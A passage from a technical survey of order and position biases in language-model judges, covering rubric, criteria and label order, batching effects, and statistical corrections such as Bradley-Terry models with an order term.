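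Xu and colleagues ran part of this experiment with scores instead of pairs of answers. They set two GPT-OSS models to low, medium and high reasoning effort. When the smaller model rated stories, a statistic for how unevenly it chose among the positions fell from 151 at low effort to 43 at medium, then rose to 58 at high. Some reasoning may have reduced the order effect, but high effort did not reduce it further.

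*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) varied the reasoning budgets of four models and measured six other biases, such as the influence of an irrelevant number on an estimate. More reasoning did not reliably reduce bias in any of them. The study shows why researchers should record how much a model actually reasons. GPT-5.1 used an average of 116 to 118 reasoning tokens whether its budget was 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192, and DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the 1,024-token limit in 79% of calls. Researchers who relied on the requested budgets could conclude that effort makes no difference when the effort had hardly changed.

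## The order of scores, criteria and labels in a grading prompt

A judge model that grades one answer at a time can't favor the first of two answers, but its prompt still contains lists. The prompt usually includes a rubric that describes what each score means, and it may also name several criteria or contain many answers to grade. Researchers have found order effects in all of these lists.

### Choosing a score from a list

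A rubric for the coherence of a story might have five lines, from "Score 1" for a story that makes no sense to "Score 5" for one that fits together perfectly. Xu and colleagues point out that a judge using such a rubric is answering a multiple-choice question with five options. If the scores always appear in ascending order, a researcher can't tell whether a judge that often gives a 5 is lenient or favors the last line.

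To separate the two, Xu and colleagues had each judge grade every answer ten times, with the score lines in a different order each time. Five of the orders count up from a different starting score and wrap around (1-2-3-4-5, 2-3-4-5-1 and so on), and the other five count down in the same way, so each score appears twice in each position. A judge that always picks the top line will give each score equally often. A judge that ignores the order will choose each position 20% of the time, even if it gives every answer a 5, so any clear departure from 20% must come from the order.

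The study covered six open-weight models and four sets of texts, two of which (stories and news summaries) had human ratings. The table shows how often each judge chose the first and last lines. The last two columns show how much the correlation with human ratings rose when the researchers averaged over the ten orders instead of repeating the standard order ten times.

| Judge | Stories: first / last line (%) | Summaries: first / last line (%) | Gain, stories | Gain, summaries |
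|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.4 / 18.9 | 27.8 / 16.8 | +0.075 | +0.083 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.2 / 20.6 | 20.3 / 21.1 | +0.021 | +0.018 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.6 / 21.2 | 20.9 / 23.7 | −0.009 | +0.050 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 17.4 / 24.3 | 18.4 / 22.9 | +0.076 | +0.011 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.3 / 24.9 | 21.6 / 24.3 | −0.004 | +0.035 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13.9 / 29.3 | 11.5 / 31.4 | +0.070 | +0.027 |

GPT-OSS-20B favored the first line, Gemma-3-27B strongly favored the last, and GPT-OSS-120B had almost no preference. No single order would therefore suit every judge.

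These figures may overstate the effect in an ordinary rubric, because eight of the ten orders break the usual sequence, as in 4-5-1-2-3. A judge might rely more on position when the scores are listed in an unusual order.

Xu and colleagues also estimated the influence of place with a statistical model in which

appeal of a score = fit with the answer + general leaning toward that score + pull of its place

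A score's position in the prompt affects how likely the judge is to choose it. Across the five positions, the standard deviation of this effect in log-odds was 0.15 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.72 for Gemma-3-27B. For Gemma-3-27B, moving a score from an average position to one that is one standard deviation more favorable roughly doubles its odds of being chosen.

Changing the wording did not remove the effect. Writing the rubric as prose instead of a list increased the average spread by 21%. Adding a worked example for each end of the scale helped most, reducing the spread by 34%.

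The position effect also varied with the number of scores. In five of the six judges, it was weakest with three or five scores and stronger with two or nine. In Gemma-3-27B, a measure of its strength rose from 0.11 with five scores to 0.22 with nine. Part of that increase comes from a change in the data, because only the story and summary datasets had nine-score rubrics. On those two alone, the five-score figure works out to about 0.15.

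### Agreement with people

Eight of the 12 gains in the table are statistically significant, all except 0.021, 0.011 and the two negative figures. On summaries, Qwen3.5-9B gained more than Gemma-3-27B, although Qwen's preference for the last line was much weaker. This does not fully fit Xu and colleagues' conclusion that averaging over orders helps only strongly biased judges.

Some of the gain from changing the order probably comes from finer scores, so the comparison with repeating one prompt may not isolate the position effect. The judges ran at a temperature of zero, so repeating the same prompt ten times usually gives the same whole number each time. Averaging the scores from ten different orders can give a number such as 3.7, which distinguishes more finely between answers. Raising the temperature also increased Qwen3.5-9B's correlation with human ratings of stories from 0.22 to 0.31,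 without shrinking its position effect.

The order of the lines can also change which answer wins. On the datasets with four competing answers per prompt, averaging over orders changed the top-scoring answer for 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these changes may be broken ties, since whole-number scores often tie two answers for first place.

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested single changes of order instead of averaging over many. When they reversed or shuffled the rubric, GPT-4o changed 19% to 28% of its scores, depending on the dataset, and Qwen3-8B changed 32% to 46%. They did not measure how many scores change when the original prompt is repeated, so the effect of order is probably somewhat smaller than these figures. Reordering was not always harmful, since GPT-4o's scores agreed slightly better with human ratings when the rubric ran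 from 5 down to 1.

The researchers advise against shuffling rubrics because it tended to reduce accuracy. This is consistent with the results of averaging, because with a single shuffled rubric one arbitrary order affects the score, while averaging scores over several orders lets some of their effects cancel.

### The order of the criteria

A prompt may ask for several scores at once, such as one each for a story's coherence, surprise and complexity. Xu and colleagues tested the effect of the order of criteria separately, by rotating six criteria for stories and four for summaries. The prompt gave a range from 1 to 5 without describing each score, so the order of score descriptions could not affect the results.

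A criterion's score depended significantly on its position in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The average gap between a criterion's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring positions was between 0.21 and 0.53 points, depending on the judge and dataset, and the largest gap was 0.80. For example, Qwen3.5-9B's engagement scores for stories were 0.52 points higher than usual when engagement came first and 0.25 points lower when it came fourth.

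GPT-OSS-120B had almost no bias toward any position in a rubric's list of scores, but the scores it gave on a criterion differed by an average of 0.25 points for stories and 0.30 for summaries depending on where that criterion appeared in the list of criteria. A developer who tests only the order of the scores could therefore miss a substantial effect from the order of the criteria.

One possible cause is a halo effect, in which the impression from one criterion influences the scores on others. Psychologists have long known of this effect in human raters. A judge model that writes its scores one after another can also read the earlier scores when it chooses the next. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how the verdict on one criterion can also change, for the same answer, depending on which other criteria are in the prompt. Rotating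 the criteria can't fully correct for that, because every order contains the same set.

Judging each criterion in a separate request avoids both problems. *Autorubric* (2026), an open-source grading tool, works this way, as do the main tests in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026). This method takes more requests and may also raise or lower the scores. In one example from the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public participation in AI, a model gave an argument 5 out of 5 for clarity when it scored clarity alone, but 4 when it scored other criteria at the same time.

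### Separating the label from the position

Each option in a prompt usually has a label as well as a position, and a standard swap test changes both at once. In *Your LLM Judge may be biased*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) separated the two using a small early model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They asked it whether each of 10,000 movie review excerpts was positive or negative. Half were positive, so a good judge should have chosen each answer about equally often.

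The table shows their four versions of the question and the answer that the model tended to favor in each.

| | Labels run A, then B | Labels run B, then A |
|---|---|---|
| "Negative" comes first | (A) Negative, (B) Positive: favors "Positive" | (B) Negative, (A) Positive: favors "Negative" |
| "Positive" comes first | (A) Positive, (B) Negative: favors "Negative" | (B) Positive, (A) Negative: favors "Positive" |

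In all four versions, the model favored the answer labeled B. The two versions in each row differ only in which label each word has, and the favored answer changed between them in both rows. A preference for one word or one position would not explain that change. The two versions on each diagonal differ only in the order of the words, which keep their labels, and the favored answer stayed the same.

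The model favored B both times when B came second (left column), and it also favored B when B came first (right column). A researcher who had tested only the left column would have concluded that the model had a recency effect.

Papadatos and Freedman then replaced the labels with P for positive and N for negative. Accuracy on negative reviews rose from 15% to 96%, while accuracy on positive ones fell from 100% to 75%. Overall accuracy rose from about 58% to 86%. The model now leaned toward "negative", which was both the second option and the one labeled N. The researchers tested only this order, so the lean could come from the option's position, the letter or the word.

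The result may not apply to current judges, but newer tests also suggest that labels matter. The Collective Intelligence Project tested several commercial models in 2025. Padolsey reports in *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* that eight models together chose "Response B" over "Response A" about 61% of the time. Neutral labels, such as "ID_123" or a symbol, reduced the preference by 4 to 7 percentage points. If that reduction applies to the 61% figure, it would leave 54% to 57%, so the labels would explain only part of the preference, and position may explain the rest. The article does not give sample sizes, so the precision of these figures is hard to judge.

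Telling the models to avoid position biases did not work reliably. With the labels (A) and (B), the instruction increased the preference for the second option by more than 5 points, and it had different effects with other labels.

Numbers are labels too, and a higher number usually means a better rating. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed that meaning by changing "5 = Excellent" to "1 = Excellent". They then subtracted each new score from 6 to return it to the original scale. If a judge followed the descriptions, its converted score would match its original score, apart from noise.

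They measured the noise by repeating the original prompt. On a set of news summaries, GPT-5.4 changed 14% of its scores when the prompt stayed the same and 18% after the reversal, so the reversal added about 4 percentage points. Gemma 4 31B changed 2% and 19%, so the reversal added about 17 points. Without the repeats, the two judges would have looked equally unstable. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, the reversal added some disagreement in 34 of 35 cases.

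Reversing the scale can also move "Excellent" from one end of the list to the other, so these figures may include some effect of position. A researcher could separate the effect of position from the effect of the numbers as with A and B, by changing the numbers while keeping the descriptions in place.

A number's associations matter most when a high score means something bad. Padolsey found that the average rating for the presence of sexism in a text was 1.68 on a scale from 1 to 5 but 3.17 on a scale from A to E, where A meant the most sexism. Models may be reluctant to give a high number to something bad. But the letter scale also ran in the opposite direction, which may explain some or all of the difference.

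### Grading many items in one prompt

Developers often put many items in one prompt so they don't pay for the same instructions each time. This can cause sequence effects like those in people who label tweets one after another.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, measured how models' verdicts changed when the same items appeared in different random batches of 25. Five small open models judged whether 2,000 online comments were harmful and whether 2,000 short student answers were correct. Moving the items to a new random batch changed 11% to 22% of the verdicts, while trivial edits, such as renaming the items or rewording the instruction, changed 4% to 8%. Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6% to 15% of their verdicts in a new batch.

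A standard accuracy check would hardly have revealed the problem. For the five small models, the area under the ROC curve changed by between −0.033 and +0.010 compared with grading each item alone. Many verdicts changed in opposite directions, so the errors largely canceled out. The overall rate of positive verdicts sometimes changed much more. Gemma 4 E4B, one of the small models, labeled 49% of comments harmful when it graded them alone and 31% when it graded them in batches.

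Most of the effect came from an item's position in the batch and the order of the other items. The choice of other items accounted for roughly 11% to 22%. Verdicts on the first item were the most stable. Reordering the rest of the batch changed 4% of them, compared with 10% to 12% of verdicts in the other positions the researchers tested.

Xie and Alanwar also edited the prompt partway through a batch to find out what influenced the next verdict. Replacing only the model's earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7% to 23% of decisions, and replacing only the texts of the other items changed 9% to 26%. Hiding earlier verdicts from the judge would therefore not remove all of the batch's influence. Smaller batches did not remove it either, since even with five items, 9% to 16% of verdicts differed from those the model gave to the same items alone.

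The effect was much smaller when the task was easy. When the models judged whether a customer review deserved at least four stars, a new batch changed 3% to 4% of decisions.

Grading items one after another in a conversation creates a similar problem. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, tested 12 models on code, online comments and meals. Each test followed 5 to 50 earlier questions whose answers were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or mixed. The most common verdict on an item changed in 15.3% of combinations of model, item and conversation history. Five earlier questions had about as much effect as 50, and the shift was larger on items where the model had been uncertain.

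The direction of the shift is less clear. Temkit reports negative scores after histories of mostly "no" answers and after balanced ones (−0.113 and −0.101). By the paper's definition, these scores mean that "no" became less common, yet the paper concludes that both histories push models toward "no". In a separate test of two models' probabilities, "yes" also became more likely after both mostly "yes" and mostly "no" histories. The experiment is good evidence that earlier turns change verdicts, but not that models copy their earlier answers.

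### What a fresh prompt prevents

Giving each item its own request prevents sequence effects only if the developer also leaves out information from earlier rounds. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, used a separate request for every judgment but sometimes told the judge that the answer was a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. They chose the earlier score at random, always below the passing mark of 4 out of 5. The extra information lowered the scores of seven of the eight judges, by 0.41 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

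The experiment can't show how much of this drop came from the number itself, because the judge was also told that the answer was a revision. In a closer look at GPT-4.1 on one creative writing task, an earlier score of 1.0 had about the same effect as one of 3.9. The judge may have been reacting to the suggestion that someone had already rejected the answer.

The researchers tested a warning to ignore the earlier information on only one summarization task with numerical scores, and it did not reduce the shift. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step made the shift larger. The warning did help in a separate test, where GPT-4.1 sorted marketing messages into three categories. A wrong earlier label reduced its accuracy from 76% to 68%, but with the warning, accuracy was 74% with or without the label. Leaving out the earlier label or score is more reliable than asking the judge to ignore it.

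Separate requests need not cost much more than batches, because some providers charge a tenth of the usual price or less to reuse instructions already processed. Suppose the instructions are 1,000 tokens long and each item is 100. In a batch of 25, each item costs the same as 140 new tokens, 100 for the item and 40 for its share of the instructions. A separate request costs the same as 1,100 new tokens without reuse and 200 with it, ignoring the verdict and the one-time cost of storing the instructions. Reuse works only if the instructions come before the item and are long enough to meet the provider's minimum.

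A verdict from a separate request is not necessarily more accurate. Xie and Alanwar compared such verdicts with the majority verdict from 15 random batches. Where the two differed, the majority matched the human label more than half the time in four of ten combinations of model and task. Separate requests also don't remove the effects of the order of scores or criteria in the rubric, since every prompt includes those lists.

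## Correcting for order by swapping, averaging or modeling it

A separate request for each pair keeps earlier items from influencing a verdict, but the judge still reads one answer before the other. Developers can balance the two orders so the position effect cancels on average, or estimate the effect and subtract it. *DIAL* tests the second approach. Cai, Fan and colleagues collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judge models, 18 with open weights and three commercial, showing every pair in both orders. The answers came from Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and PandaLM (a benchmark of five small, older models), and people had already judged the same pairs.

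### A Bradley-Terry model with an order term

The Bradley-Terry model predicts a verdict from the difference between two scores. *DIAL* adds one term for order:

logit(p) = s_i − s_j + a·b

Here p is the chance that the judge prefers item i to item j, and logit(p) is its log-odds. The items' scores are s_i and s_j. The sign a is +1 when item i comes first and −1 when it comes second. The judge's position advantage is b, which is positive if the judge favors the first position. Davidson and Beaver proposed this kind of model in 1977, and sports statisticians use the same term to model home advantage. In *DIAL* the items are chat models, and each judge has its own scores and its own b.

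Suppose a judge slightly prefers system Y to system X, so that X's score is 0.3 lower, and also favors the first position with b = 0.8. X wins 62% of verdicts when it comes first and 25% when it comes second. If X comes first in 75% of the comparisons, it wins about 53% overall and looks like the better system. If each system comes first half the time, X wins about 44%, close to the 43% it would get from a judge with no position effect.

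### Balanced orders shrink the lead

Balancing works less well when the position effect is strong. A judge with b = 2.35 picks the first of two equally good answers 91% of the time. If X is better than Y by 0.5 in log-odds, it would win 62% of verdicts without a position effect. With this judge, it wins about 95% when it comes first and 14% when it comes second, an average of about 54%. X still wins more often than Y, but its lead in log-odds falls from 0.5 to 0.16.

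Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a rule for the size of this loss in *OSCAR*. Let D be the share of first-position choices minus the share of second-position choices when the answers are equally good. When the true lead is small, balancing preserves about 1 − D² of it. A judge that picks the first of two equal answers 60% of the time (D = 0.2) loses 4% of the lead. At 75% the loss is 25%, and at 90% it is 64%.

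The rule fits real judges well. Liu and colleagues reanalyzed 65,208 published verdicts from four datasets, using models that estimate each judge's sensitivity, meaning how strongly its verdicts respond to a difference in quality. On one dataset, they estimated the position effects from some questions and the sensitivities from others. Across 15 judges, leaving out the order term lowered sensitivity by almost exactly the predicted amount (a correlation of 0.99 between the logarithms of the observed and predicted ratios). Judging each pair in both orders and averaging did not fully correct this. Llama 4 Scout's sensitivity was 54% of its value with an order term, but the median judge kept 93%, so the loss was small for most judges.

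A uniform loss would not change a ranking made from one judge's verdicts, but it can mislead a developer who combines several judges, because a judge with a strong position effect looks as though it can't tell good answers from bad ones. When Liu and colleagues added the order term, different judges ranked as the three least sensitive on three of the four datasets. On MT-Bench the top-ranked system changed from claude-v1 to GPT-4, which matches the ranking from human votes.

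Liu and colleagues also report that the order term reduced the error in predicting unseen judge verdicts by 14–23%. That figure overstates the practical gain, because a model that accounts for answer order will predict a biased judge's verdicts better even if it ranks the systems no better. The order term reduced the error in predicting human votes by only about 1.5%, though this reduction was statistically significant.

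Averaging also shrinks small leads proportionally more than large ones. Suppose A leads B by 2 points and B leads C by 2, so A leads C by 4. With b = 2.35, averaging the two orders reduces the 2-point leads to 0.85 and the 4-point lead to 2.42. The two smaller leads now add up to only 1.70, so no set of scores can reproduce all three results. *DIAL* proves that this mismatch normally occurs when three systems have all been compared with each other and b is not zero. The best-fitting scores may still be close enough for many purposes, especially when b is small.

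If the judge model's probabilities for "A" and "B" are available, a developer should average the log-odds from the two orders instead of the percentages. In the example with a 0.5-point lead, X's log-odds are 2.85 when it comes first and −1.85 when it comes second. Their average is 0.5, which gives the correct 62%. This does not work with a single verdict in each order, because a win rate of 0% or 100% has infinite log-odds.

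### Six corrections compared

Besides training a judge to be consistent, a developer has six main ways to deal with order effects. The table applies each one to the same judge and pair of systems (a lead of 0.5 and b = 2.35), assuming that the judge must pick a winner and that its verdicts in the two orders are independent. The correct result for X is 62%.

| Correction | Verdicts per pair | Result for X | Remaining bias |
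|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 1 | 54% on average | Leads too small; chance imbalances |
| Counterbalancing | 1 | 54% | Leads too small |
| Judging twice and averaging | 2 | 54% | Leads too small |
| Calling disagreements ties | 2 | 13% wins, 5% losses, 82% ties | Order effects look like equal quality |
| Discarding disagreements | 2 | 73% of the 18% of pairs that remain | Leads too large; mostly easy pairs |
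| Fitting b | 1 to 2 | 62% | Any effect that a constant b does not describe |

**Random order** requires no extra comparisons, but chance can leave it uneven. In 100 comparisons between two systems, one could easily come first 60 times. With b = 0.8, it would then win about 54% of verdicts even if the two were equally good. More comparisons reduce the effect of this imbalance, but each individual verdict remains as distorted as before. Krosnick and Alwin raised the same objection about survey answers.

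**Counterbalancing** removes the chance imbalance without requiring more judgments, if it is applied to every pair of systems and every judge. Otherwise, a system might come first in half of its comparisons overall, but always against strong opponents and never against weak ones. Liu and colleagues warn that balancing only the totals does not give the same protection as balancing within each comparison.

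**Judging twice and averaging** doubles the number of verdicts. On average it gives the same result as counterbalancing, so it shrinks leads just as much, but it also shows which verdicts depend on order. A developer who only wants to rank systems may do better to judge twice as many prompts once each, because a second verdict on the same two answers adds less information than a verdict on a new prompt.

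**Calling disagreements ties** gives the same score as averaging if each tie counts as half a win. But it can mislead a developer who reads the ties as evidence of equal quality. In the table's example, 82% of the pairs end in a tie even though X is clearly better. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* avoids this by counting four outcomes separately: the same winner in both orders, the same position in both orders, a tie in both orders, and a tie in only one order.

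Soumik tested this rule with five judges in *A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies in LLM-as-a-Judge Pipelines* (2026). On 400 MT-Bench pairs, agreement with human verdicts rose by 0.7 to 4.7 points, and only the largest gain, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, was statistically significant. On LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially attractive, agreement fell by 1.5 to 11.1 points for all five judges. Soumik concludes that the rule throws away correct verdicts.

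Much of the contrast between LLMBar and MT-Bench comes from the scoring. LLMBar has no ties among its correct answers, so every tie counts as an error. Suppose order decides a judge's verdict on 20% of pairs. If the judge gives one verdict per pair, with the order balanced across pairs, it gets about half of these right by chance. If it calls them all ties, it gets none right, and its score drops by about 10 points even though its judgments are no worse. MT-Bench includes human ties, so some of the new ties match the human verdict. Whether it helps to count order-dependent verdicts as ties therefore depends partly on how often the reference verdicts are ties.

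The same reasoning suggests that about 22% of GPT-4o's verdicts on LLMBar depended on order, since its agreement fell by 11.1 points. This seems to conflict with Soumik's other finding that position bias was negligible in all five judges. But he measured that bias with pairs of identical answers, on which a judge can declare a tie, and he counted only the overall lean toward one position.

The number of ties also depends on the prompt. With a basic prompt, 32.8% of Claude Sonnet 4's results on MT-Bench were ties under this rule. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and scores on several criteria, the share fell to 12.5%, and agreement with people rose from 58.8% to 69.5%. The basic prompt, rather than the answers, evidently caused many of the original ties.

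Some applications need a winner even when the two orders disagree. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) runs knockout-style comparisons between candidate solutions and, in that case, picks one of the two at random. On average this gives the same result as counting half a win for each, but it adds some noise.

**Discarding disagreements** makes leads too large. A pair is kept only if the judge chooses the same answer twice, which squares the odds. X's true odds of 1.65 to 1 become 2.72 to 1, so X wins 73% of the remaining pairs. The effect of position cancels out of this calculation, so discarding exaggerates leads even when the judge is noisy but has no position bias. A reward model trained on the remaining pairs would greatly overrate X's answers.

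Discarding also removes more hard pairs than easy ones. For *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker asked judges which of two school texts was easier to understand. GPT-5.4-mini was consistent on 66% of the quarter of pairs closest in teachers' ratings and 96% of the quarter furthest apart. If a dataset began with equal numbers of close and distant pairs, 59% of those left after discarding would be distant. For Gemma 3 4B, which was consistent on 9% and 46%, the figure would be 84%. The training data would have fewer examples of the fine distinctions that a developer of a good system most needs.

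The loss of data can be severe on hard comparisons. *ZooWork-ShopRanker* (2026) had three judge models compare products that an online shop's existing system ranked next to each other. A judge counted as abstaining if it declared a tie or changed its choice when the order changed. Of the 10,511 pairs in the released data, Gemma 4 31B decided 92.7%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 66.1% and Qwen3.5-122B only 18.6%. All three decided and agreed on 1,843 pairs, or 17.5%. The labels for these pairs may be very reliable, but the pairs are a poor sample of the original comparisons.

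*CriterAlign* (2026) discards less. Its judge compares two pieces of code on several criteria and drops only those on which its verdict changes when the order is swapped. Before filtering, the verdicts on individual criteria favored answer A by 12.9 points. Afterward, the majority verdicts favored B by 0.9 points, while people favored A by 1.6. The near-even split is reassuring but expected, since the filter keeps only verdicts that don't depend on position, and it doesn't show that those verdicts are correct.

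Keeping inconsistent pairs as half-wins usually does little harm to a ranking. Gemma 3 4B chose the same text in both orders on only 22% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano, but their rankings matched the teachers' almost equally well (correlations of 0.68 and 0.69). Across 12 combinations of judge and dataset, ranking quality had a correlation of 0.90 with consistency on the pairs furthest apart, but only 0.25 with consistency on the closest pairs.

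**Fitting b** requires the developer to record the order of every comparison, which takes almost no effort, and to show at least some pairs in both orders. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) describes a free package that estimates an order effect along with the scores, so a developer who already has verdicts in both orders can fit b without collecting more data. But fitting b can't correct a judge whose choices barely depend on quality. In one of the datasets Liu and colleagues studied, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B chose the first answer in over 99% of swapped comparisons, and its estimated sensitivity was zero even with the order term.

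### When the data can reveal b

If X always comes before Y, we can't use the verdicts to separate the effect of quality from the effect of position. Statisticians call the position effect b identifiable when only one value of b fits the comparisons.

This can be checked on a graph with a point for each system and a line for each comparison. *DIAL* proves that the data determine the scores and b under two conditions. The lines must connect all the points, directly or through other points, and the order signs around at least one closed loop must not sum to zero. Each step around the loop counts as +1 if it goes from the system shown first to the one shown second, and −1 if it goes the other way.

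The shortest loop compares one pair in both orders. The step from X to Y uses the comparison with X first and counts +1. The step back to X uses the comparison with Y first and also counts +1. The total is 2, so b is identifiable.

A loop of three systems also works, even if nobody ever swaps a pair. Suppose A always comes before B, B before C, and A before C. The log-odds are

A over B = s_A − s_B + b

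B over C = s_B − s_C + b

A over C = s_A − s_C + b

Adding the first two and subtracting the third leaves b. If b were zero, A's lead over C would equal the sum of the two smaller leads, so any gap between them is the order effect.

The signs do cancel if the developer compares only two new systems, A and B, with two old ones, C and D, and always puts the new ones first. The loop from A to C to B to D and back to A has the signs +1, −1, +1 and −1. Raising both new systems' scores by one point and lowering b by one point would leave the predicted verdicts unchanged. Comparing every system with a single baseline that always comes second reveals just as little about b, because the lines form no loop.

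Estimates from three-way loops count every departure from the Bradley-Terry model as an order effect, but leads may fail to add up for other reasons, such as one system being unusually good at the kind of prompt that another handles badly. Estimates from swapped pairs don't require leads to add up. Ordinary preference datasets also tend to have just two answers per prompt, so if each answer has its own score, only pairs shown in both orders can be used to estimate b.

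For swapped pairs with forced choices, two counts from the swap test are enough for an estimate:

b = ½ × ln(pairs with the first position chosen twice / pairs with the second position chosen twice)

The difference in quality cancels out of the ratio. With GPT-4o-mini's counts from *BayesJudge* (27 and 273), b is −1.16. This corresponds to a 76% preference for the second position, the same figure that the paper's full statistical model produced. The standard error of b is about 0.10, but it would be about 0.45 with a twentieth as many pairs, so a very small swap test gives only a rough correction.

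### Swapping only 5% of the pairs

Cai and colleagues tested whether a few swaps are enough in practice. They chose the five judges whose verdicts had changed most often when the order of the answers changed on Chatbot Arena, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral Small 3.2. For each pair of chat models, they kept all the verdicts with one particular model first and only 5% of those in the reverse order. A method that ignores order then gives an unearned advantage to whichever model usually comes first.

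The researchers combined these verdicts with a small number of human comparisons (300 for Chatbot Arena, 80 for MT-Bench and 60 for PandaLM) and measured how well the resulting scores predicted other human verdicts. A Bradley-Terry model that ignored both order and which judge gave each verdict did much worse than it did with balanced data. The versions of *DIAL* with an order term stayed stable on all three benchmarks. They also stayed stable when the researchers added eight artificial judges that chose the first answer 90% of the time regardless of its content. The versions without an order term got worse when these judges were added.

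On Chatbot Arena, the researchers reduced the share of swapped verdicts to zero, and the order-aware versions still worked. Loops of three or more chat models make this possible. This is more likely with 20 chat models, where nearly every pair has been compared, than in a small comparison of two or three systems.

The test supports fitting b when most of the data has a lopsided order, such as an old dataset that a developer can't afford to judge again in full. Swapping 5% of the pairs adds 5% more judgments, compared with 100% for judging everything twice. But the researchers chose judges for their large order effects, so the correction would matter less for a typical judge. Order effects varied widely in size and differed in direction across all 21 judges, which is a good reason to fit a separate b for each judge.

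A simulation with known values of b used ten items and four judges, and showed one item of each pair first 75% of the time. After 20,000 verdicts, the typical error in the estimate of b was 0.039. Methods without an order term assume b is zero, so their error of 0.68 is the typical size of b in the simulation.

*DIAL* leaves out ties, which removes about 7% of the verdicts on Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench and 11% on PandaLM. Counting ties as half-wins led to the same general conclusions. However, a judge may declare more ties in one order than in the other, which the model can't represent. Statisticians have extended the Bradley-Terry model to include both ties and order effects, as Glickman (2025) explains in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*.

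### When b changes with quality

*DIAL* gives each judge a single b, but a judge's position effect may differ from pair to pair. Cai and colleagues simulated this by adding random variation to b. As the standard deviation of this variation rose from 0 to 1, the agreement between the estimated and true rankings (1 means identical) fell from 0.97 to 0.93, still above the 0.89 from 800 human comparisons alone. The simulation is a mild test because the variation was unrelated to the quality of the answers.

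Variation in order bias can distort the results more when it follows quality. Some models favor the first option when both are good and a later one when both are poor, as in the choices between résumés and colors. Suppose a judge has b = 1 on easy prompts, where two equally good systems both answer well, and b = −1 on hard prompts, where both answer badly. A developer shows system X first on all the easy prompts and second on all the hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Each system appears first equally often, but X gets an advantage of 1 on every prompt and wins 73% of the verdicts.

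Fitting a constant b makes this problem worse because the fit appears to confirm the wrong result. The model fits the data perfectly with a one-point lead for X and b = 0, so the developer would conclude that X is better and that the judge has no position effect. Sorting prompts by difficulty and then changing the response order halfway through a batch would be enough to cause this.

Choosing the order at random for each prompt prevents the false lead, because X then comes first on about half of the prompts of each kind. But the fitted b would still be zero, so it would not show that balancing shrinks small leads by 21% on both kinds of prompt. If the judge's probabilities are available, averaging the log-odds of the two orders avoids both errors, because the position effect cancels within each pair, whatever its size, as long as it helps the first answer equally in both orders.

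A developer can also estimate b separately for easy and hard prompts, or let it change gradually with quality. Glickman proposes a model of the second kind:

order effect = fixed part + slope × average strength of the pair

He developed it for chess, where White moves first. Stronger players may be better at exploiting that advantage, but the evidence from 11,802 games between tournament players was inconclusive. For a judge like the one in the example, the slope would be positive, and the order effect would change from negative to positive as the answers improved. Estimating the slope reliably requires swapped pairs at several levels of quality, so a developer who swaps only 5% of the pairs should choose them from across the whole range.

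### Biases that swapping can't separate from quality

An order term can be separated from answer quality because the same answer can appear in either position, but the answer's length and style stay the same when it moves. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model with a separate quality score for each answer therefore can't distinguish quality from a bonus for length. Suppose a long answer beats a short one with log-odds of 1. The long answer may be one point better, or the two may be equally good and the judge may give a one-point bonus for length. Both explanations predict the same verdict in every comparison, with any opponent and in either order.

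More data does not help. When the researchers increased the number of comparisons 26-fold, the verdicts still contained no information about how to divide the lead between quality and length. A statistical program will often report a number anyway because it makes an assumption by default, typically that quality and length are unrelated. Arena's style controls avoid the problem by giving each model one score for all its answers, but this requires assuming that a model's longer answers are not better for reasons unrelated to style.

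Removing the length effect can therefore help or hurt. Xu, Zeng and colleagues built test answers from true and false statements and padded some of them with empty elaboration, so length was unrelated to quality. They measured what share of the five best answers each method placed in its top five. Counting wins found 61%, as did a majority vote over both orders, since swapping does not correct for length. Correcting for length raised the figure to 85%. But on real summaries, where longer ones tended to be better, a similar correction lowered the figure from 52% to 43%.

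Two remedies add the missing information. In the first, the developer writes the same content in a short and a long version and has the judge compare them. The versions are equal in quality, so any preference must come from length or position, and swapping their order separates those two effects. This works only if the extra words add nothing.

In the second remedy, the developer turns on the length correction only if it improves agreement with a small set of trusted verdicts from people or a stronger judge. With ten or more trusted verdicts, this check never allowed a harmful correction in tests on 60 sets of answers, though the true failure rate could be as high as 6%. But even with 40 trusted verdicts, it allowed the correction in only 59% of the cases where length was irrelevant to quality.

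A judge's preference for answers from its own model family raises a similar difficulty. Liu and colleagues show that if all the judges and systems belong to just two families, no analysis of the verdicts can determine whether one family is better or each judge favors its own. Adding a judge from a third family makes it possible to distinguish the two explanations, provided that this judge favors neither of the first two families.

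Judges can also share a preference that people do not have, so *DIAL* includes human comparisons. It split the Chatbot Arena prompts into 6,910 in English and 828 in other languages. With all the available human labels for the non-English prompts, a statistical test rejected the judges' overall ranking as a description of human preferences in every usable trial, even though the verdicts were balanced and the model included an order term. The test no longer rejected the judges' ranking when the researchers estimated it from the non-English prompts alone.

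## Training on the verdicts of model judges

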